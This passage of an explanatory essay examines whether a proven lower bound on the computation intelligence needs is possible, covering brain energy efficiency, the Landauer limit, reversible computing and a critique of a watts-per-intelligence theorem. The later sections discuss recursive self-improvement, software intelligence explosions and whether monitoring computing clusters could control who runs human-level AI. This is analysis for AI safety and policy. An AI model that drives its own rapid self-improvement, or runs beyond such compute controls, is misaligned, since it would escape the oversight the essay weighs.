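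Critics replied that a company can also get more computing by buying more chips and electricity, without improving efficiency. Byrnes pointed out that a machine that matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but answered that at 20 kilowatts each, all the energy the world produces would support only 250 million such machines, and that chip production was a tighter limit. These limits would slow a takeoff, but they depend on the size of the economy, not on how close the brain is to maximum efficiency.

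### Efficiency at what

The brain's energy efficiency is a poor guide to what computers can do, just as a bird's efficiency is a poor guide to what aircraft can do. A bird flies a long way on very little food, while an airliner burns vastly more energy but carries hundreds of passengers across the Atlantic in a few hours. Our ancestors had to find food to power their brains, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but neither limit applies to a data centre.

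The brain could also operate each synapse efficiently while using many more synapses than a task needs. One participant in the prize thread compared the brain to gas in a container. Simulating the gas particles might take 10¹⁵ operations a second with no possible shortcut, but this does not mean that the gas performs that many useful operations. Similarly, even if no machine could imitate every synapse with much less energy than the brain uses, a different design could think as well with far less.

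Cannell replied that people count a graphics processor's operations without asking whether a student's program wastes them. How well a program uses its hardware is a question about software. Counting operations this way is fair for comparing hardware, but the 2010 argument holds only if the brain's software is also near the minimum.

Cannell's argument relies mainly on vision. People recognise complex scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, and each layer of the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about 10 to 100 sequential steps. He considers this close to the fewest possible, and extends the claim to other abilities because the same kind of brain tissue can learn to process sound. But a few sequential steps can still involve an enormous number of parallel operations, and a brain made of slow parts had to work that way. Cannell also says there is a strong case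 that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Deriving a minimum energy for intelligence would also require a proof of how many bits a thinking machine has to erase. Without that proof, even a brain working exactly at the Landauer limit would not show that intelligence needs 20 watts.

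In principle, a reversible computer can avoid nearly all erasures. When an ordinary computer adds x and y and keeps only the sum, it loses information. If it keeps x as well, it can recover y by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to extend this to any computation:

1. Run the computation and save enough information at each step to undo it.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
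3. Run the computation backwards, which restores the rest of the memory to its original state without erasing it.

This takes about twice as many steps and requires memory for the record. A computation of 10¹² steps that records one bit per step needs an extra 125 gigabytes, although later versions of the method use less memory but more steps.

Cannell expects reversible computers to be large, slow and easily disturbed. An ordinary computer removes small errors whenever it resets a bit, but in a reversible one they build up until the machine spends energy erasing them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that physicists mostly ignore the subject because they consider it a non-starter. These are good reasons not to expect a reversible AI soon, but a lower bound has to cover every possible machine, including impractical ones. Cannell has since agreed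 that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

A machine that runs indefinitely seems unable to avoid erasing some information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) explains that a brain or computer can absorb only a finite amount of entropy, a measure of disorder, before it has to push some into its surroundings. The notes also say that researchers still dispute parts of the theory behind Landauer's limit.

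Sensory input gives a rough idea of how small this minimum could be. Cannell estimates that a person sees about five images a second, each compressible to about 100,000 bits. A machine with a full memory would have to erase 500,000 bits a second to make room for new images. At body temperature this requires about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, and the brain uses about 10¹⁶ times as much. The provable minimum is tiny, as is the bound on operations from reading the input.

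### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect energy with intelligence directly. The paper scores a system by its performance on a fixed list of tasks, with more weight on the harder ones, and divides the power it uses by this score. Its first theorem is:

Φ ≥ F × k × T × ln 2 / (α × τ)

- Φ is the system's power in watts divided by its intelligence score.
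- F is the hardware's overhead, the number of times more energy it uses than the Landauer minimum.
- τ is the length of time over which the system runs.
- α is the most that one irreversible operation, meaning one that erases a bit, can add to the score.

The proof takes two lines. If the system performs N irreversible operations, its power is F × N × kT ln 2 / τ. Perrier assumes that its score is at most α × N. Dividing the power by the score cancels N and leaves the bound.

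The energy bound therefore depends on α, which the paper gives no way to calculate. Suppose a system scores 100 in one second on hardware with no overhead. If α is 10⁻¹⁰, it needs at least 10¹² erasures, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ watts. If α is 10⁻²⁰, it needs at least 10²² erasures, or about 30 watts, which is more than the brain uses. To find the true value of α, someone would have to prove the minimum number of erasures a given score requires, which is the original problem.

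Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning is irreversible, because a planner merges possible histories and overwrites its memory. Practical planners do this, but Bennett's method allows a machine to work through the same possibilities, keep the decision and undo the rest. A look-up table is an even simpler counterexample, since a machine can find a stored reply in few operations without erasing the table. If α has to cover machines like these, it may be so large that the bound is useless. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversible computation is an assumption, and that its scope is unclear.

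Two further theorems are meant to limit the intelligence a system gets per watt and the intelligence it gains per joule when it changes its own structure. The stated limits depend on how probable the change in the system is and how hard it would be to reconstruct the old state from the new one. The proofs do not seem to establish these limits. The first assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of bits the change irreversibly adds to the system's description, and that power is at least proportional to the same number. Dividing intelligence by power cancels that number, and the probability and the difficulty of reconstruction disappear with it. The second proof follows the same steps and has the same problem.

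## What a lower bound would mean for progress in AI

Suppose someone proved that no machine can match a person with fewer operations than the brain performs. The last premise of the 2010 argument, that software can gain little once a system works close to the minimum, is true by definition. But the commenter drew a larger conclusion from it, that recursive self-improvement in software would end.

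### How much software could still save

If a system uses C operations for some ability and the minimum is L, better software can cut the cost by a factor of at most C/L. If software becomes g times more efficient every year, the savings run out after

log(C/L) / log(g) years

If software improved sixfold each year, a rate chosen for illustration, it would close a hundredfold gap to the lower bound in about 2.6 years and a gap of 10¹⁰ in about 13. The second gap is a hundred million times wider but takes only five times as long to close. Real progress would probably slow down before it reached the bound. After two years at this rate, the hundredfold gap would have shrunk to less than threefold, so software could not improve sixfold again in the third year.

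C is the computation the AI system uses, and the first human-level AI may be far less efficient than the brain. If it needs 10¹⁹ operations per second and the minimum is 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, better software could still reduce its computation by a factor of 10,000, which is about five years of sixfold annual gains. A minimum near the brain's level would leave little room for improvement only if the system were already about as efficient as the brain.

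A proved bound can also be far below the true minimum, in which case C/L overstates the possible reduction in computing. For example, the proved minimum for vision with a million-pixel camera is only about 10⁷ operations per second. For a system that uses 10¹⁵, this bound allows a 10⁸-fold reduction, equal to about ten years of sixfold annual gains.

### What a larger budget buys

A lower bound for human-level intelligence applies to only one level of ability. A machine with a thousand times the minimum computing resources might do the work of a thousand people, do one person's work much faster, or solve problems that no person can. The bound does not determine which of these is possible or how useful it would be.

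Some evidence suggests that AI improves less and less with each increase in computing. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observed that language models' scores on many tests rose with the logarithm of their size. On one group of tasks, a tenfold increase in size added about 4 points out of 100. A larger model also needs more training data, so a model 100 times as large takes about 10,000 times as much computing to train. Barak therefore suggested that a year after building a virtual sixth-grader, engineers might have a virtual seventh-grader rather than a virtual Einstein. But he noted that the largest model of the time had improved faster than this pattern predicted, and both patterns come from test results rather than mathematical proof.

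A minimum number of operations would not limit how far the price of each operation could fall. Cannell's argument about energy might imply such a limit, but it depends on how engineers build computers, not on how many operations intelligence needs. A lower bound on the computation needed to run a system also would not limit how much less computation training could take.

### Complexity as an argument against powerful AI

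*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer known as Gwern, examines a broader argument that complexity theory makes powerful AI unlikely to change much. In outline, the argument is:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, so nobody can solve large examples of them.
2. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
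3. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.
4. AI systems will therefore have only small effects, even all together.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks every premise is doubtful or false. An agent can often accept an approximate answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees worse than a person can navigate by barcodes on the floor.

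Gwern objects to the second step because complexity classes ignore constant factors and a powerful agent can obtain more computing. How much the extra computing helps depends on the task. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle inputs about 32 times larger if the number of steps grows with the square of the input size, but only about ten more items if the steps double with each extra item. The second step is therefore reasonable only for problems that take exponential time.

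Small advantages can also have large effects, especially in competition. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If every game produced a winner, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This argument is strong for markets, wars and elections, where doing slightly better than a rival can decide the outcome, but weaker for a task such as curing a disease, where the difficulty does not come from an opponent.

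Gwern's comparison with animals covers a wider range of abilities. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but does not seem 284 times as intelligent. A person has 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Even if each added neuron contributed less than the one before, humans transformed the planet. This is strong evidence that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences, but weaker evidence that the change will be fast, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains.

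The writer Ramez Naam made the most specific case for diminishing returns. In one model he published, a designer with an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI at level 2 has twice its designer's ability, so it can design an AI at a level √2 times its own, or about 2.8. The next AIs reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and none gets past 4.

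Gwern objects that Naam's model holds computing fixed. If each AI also has twice as much computing as the one before it, and can do twice as much design work with it, the levels of ability are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Gwern adds that improvement can matter without continuing forever, as long as it ends well above the human level. Even Naam's model ends at four times the ability of the original designers.

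Naam's side can still reasonably reply that someone has to supply the extra computing. If the amount needed doubles with each designer, the tenth needs 512 times as much as the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. Gwern's essay refutes the claim that complexity theory makes AI weak, but it does not show that AI can improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

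### How fast training costs have fallen

Recent estimates of how fast software improves mostly concern training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Llama models. Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way but at several sizes, so the differences between them show how much capability rises with training computation alone.

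On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the training computation was multiplied by e (about 2.7). Among the best models over time, capability rose by about 0.30 units a year more than the increase in computation could explain. A year of better software therefore raised capability as much as multiplying the computation by e^(0.30/0.168), or about six.

This figure is very uncertain because the estimates from the three families differ. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that a new technique saves the same proportion of computation in small training runs as in large ones.

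*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures how quickly the training computation needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training computation. The median line shows a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average of the lines shows a 60-fold fall. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. A hundredfold gap in training computation would close in a year and a half at the 20-fold rate, but would take more than six years at the twofold rate.

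Some of this progress may not be available to someone who starts with a small computer. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates the gain at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It says better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. Developers may also tune their models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

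Another part of the gain depends on the size of the training run. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared a modern transformer with an older network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. When companies use more computation for training, they therefore gain more from an old invention, and this can look like a series of new inventions. The experiment used small networks, so it is unclear whether the advantage keeps growing in today's largest training runs.

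These results are upper bounds on the training needed for particular scores. The amount of training used to reach those scores has fallen, so earlier systems must have used much more than the minimum. But the decline doesn't establish what the minimum is, or how much training a human-level system would need.

### Smaller models and the cost of running them

The computation needed to run a model can fall even when the computation needed to train it does not. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses only about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion or so, and therefore needs nearly 50 times fewer operations per token.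 The saving per answer can be much smaller because the newer model may write a long chain of thought first, and it would disappear if the model wrote 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

Li quotes an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning tests falls about elevenfold a year, but found no such fall for obscure facts. Running costs for a given reasoning score should fall at a similar rate if answers stay the same length.

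Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent as much computation. DistilBERT is good evidence about the size of a finished system, but because the original had to be trained first, it is poor evidence about the total computation needed to produce one from scratch.

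*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes an even smaller network with 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3 70B. It solved 45 per cent of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. It solved 8 per cent in the harder second version. Both scores were higher than those of several much larger language models of the time. The network applies the same few layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer, so it saves memory by doing more operations.

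This result shows that 7 million parameters are enough for those scores on those puzzles. It is not an upper bound for general intelligence, because the network was trained on puzzles of the same kind and cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The result also shows that a large language model's size is a poor guide to the minimum size needed for any single task it performs.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

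Even if software uses far more computing than the minimum, AI systems may not be able to close the gap on their own. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stayed the same. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in different ways.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how easy it is to discover better ones, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The elasticities along a loop multiply, and the two loops add up:

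direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI × effect of AI on research)

If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on AI is 0.5 and the effect of AI on research is 0.8. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes the next improvements arrive about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the doubling needed to keep the same percentage growth. If the effect of AI on research rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

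Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of test scores, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is about 9 per cent, and they find that it has been growing. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15 per cent gain would make it about four times as productive. Two of the researchers discuss an earlier version of the paper in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

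The model also shows how a lower bound could slow the process. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If a training run has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, cutting one part's computing by a factor of 1,000 saves only about half the total. A large minimum for a single necessary part could therefore prevent most of the improvement, even if everything else could be done with almost no computing.

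Other limits could take effect first. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a great deal of computing to develop and test, so AI researchers might lack the computing to find out which of their ideas work. But profits from AI can pay for more hardware, an effect that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, they find that fully automating software research, and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Since nothing real can grow to infinity, this result is best read as very fast growth until some limit stops it.

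Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI progress can accelerate without new hardware, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A lower bound would matter most in this case, because it would limit how many human-level systems the existing hardware could run. For example, 100,000 processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could run at most 100,000 such systems at human speed if the minimum is 10¹⁵ operations per second, but might run 100 million if it is 10¹². Even 100,000 tireless researchers could change a field considerably, though, and the bound would not prevent the same hardware from running fewer but more capable systems.

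### Who could run human-level AI

The minimum also matters for policy, because some people hope governments can prevent dangerous AI by monitoring the large computing clusters that run it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that this plan makes sense if human-level AI needs thousands of expensive processors, but not if it can run on one gaming computer, as he thinks likely. By early 2023, people had bought about 130,000 of the graphics cards he has in mind, apparently mostly for home use. He concludes that if a gaming computer is enough, only extraordinary measures, such as totalitarian surveillance, could control who runs such an AI.

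One counterargument Byrnes considers is that larger systems will always be more capable, so responsible organisations with big clusters could protect everyone from careless people with small machines. He replies that some dangers depend on what an AI can do, however capable other AIs are. If an AI as able as von Neumann could help someone release a new pandemic, it would still be dangerous even if a government had a more intelligent one. Powerful institutions might also fail to act, as he thinks they have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

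The other counterargument is that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest clusters, and that by the time small machines can run them, people will have advanced AI to help with the problem. Byrnes answers that a small company or university group might discover the crucial method, since researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. He also thinks people shouldn't put off planning now because AI might advise them later.

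Both replies are reasonable, but the first leaves out the number of copies. Even if one gaming computer can run a human-level AI, running a million of them takes about a million such computers. In that case, controlling large clusters would do little to prevent harm that a single system could cause, but it could still limit any plan that needs many AI systems.

Training a human-level system might be easier to control than running one. Byrnes contrasts two estimates of how much more computation training takes than a year of running. Raising a person to be an engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million.

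If training takes as much computing as running the system for 20 years, and one graphics card can run it, the same card could train it in 20 years. A thousand cards could do it in about a week if the work divided perfectly between them. If training instead takes as much computing as 300 million years of running, it would need about 8 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 100,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B. Only a few organisations could attempt that. Byrnes doubts that this would limit access for long, because somebody would eventually leak the trained model, and adapting it for a new purpose would take far less computing than training it.

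A fixed limit on training computation would also become less effective as software improves. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leading company's computing could train a system with that ability about four years later. The delay would be about ten years if the computation needed fell twofold a year, and a little over two years at MIRI's figure of 20-fold. A lower bound on training would show a level below which the computation needed cannot fall. If small developers depend on imitating larger models, restricting access to those models might slow the decline.

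*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, tries to find a level of hardware that would be safe for anyone to own. It judges the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly dangerous and a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory, almost certainly safe, partly because a plain list of 10,000 English words would not fit in its memory. These two levels differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and the author does not know how to narrow the gap. Demonstrations of small, capable systems can only lower the level that counts as dangerous, so showing that a machine is safe requires a lower bound on the hardware that general intelligence needs.

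Such a bound would have to cover memory as well as speed, because a machine with enough memory but a thousandth of the required speed could still run the same program, taking 1,000 hours to do an hour's thinking. People can also connect small computers into large ones, so the limit for each machine would have to be far below the proved minimum. The post suggests a safety margin of at least 1,000 times, and concludes that desktop computers would have to be substantially less powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer the size of a bank card.
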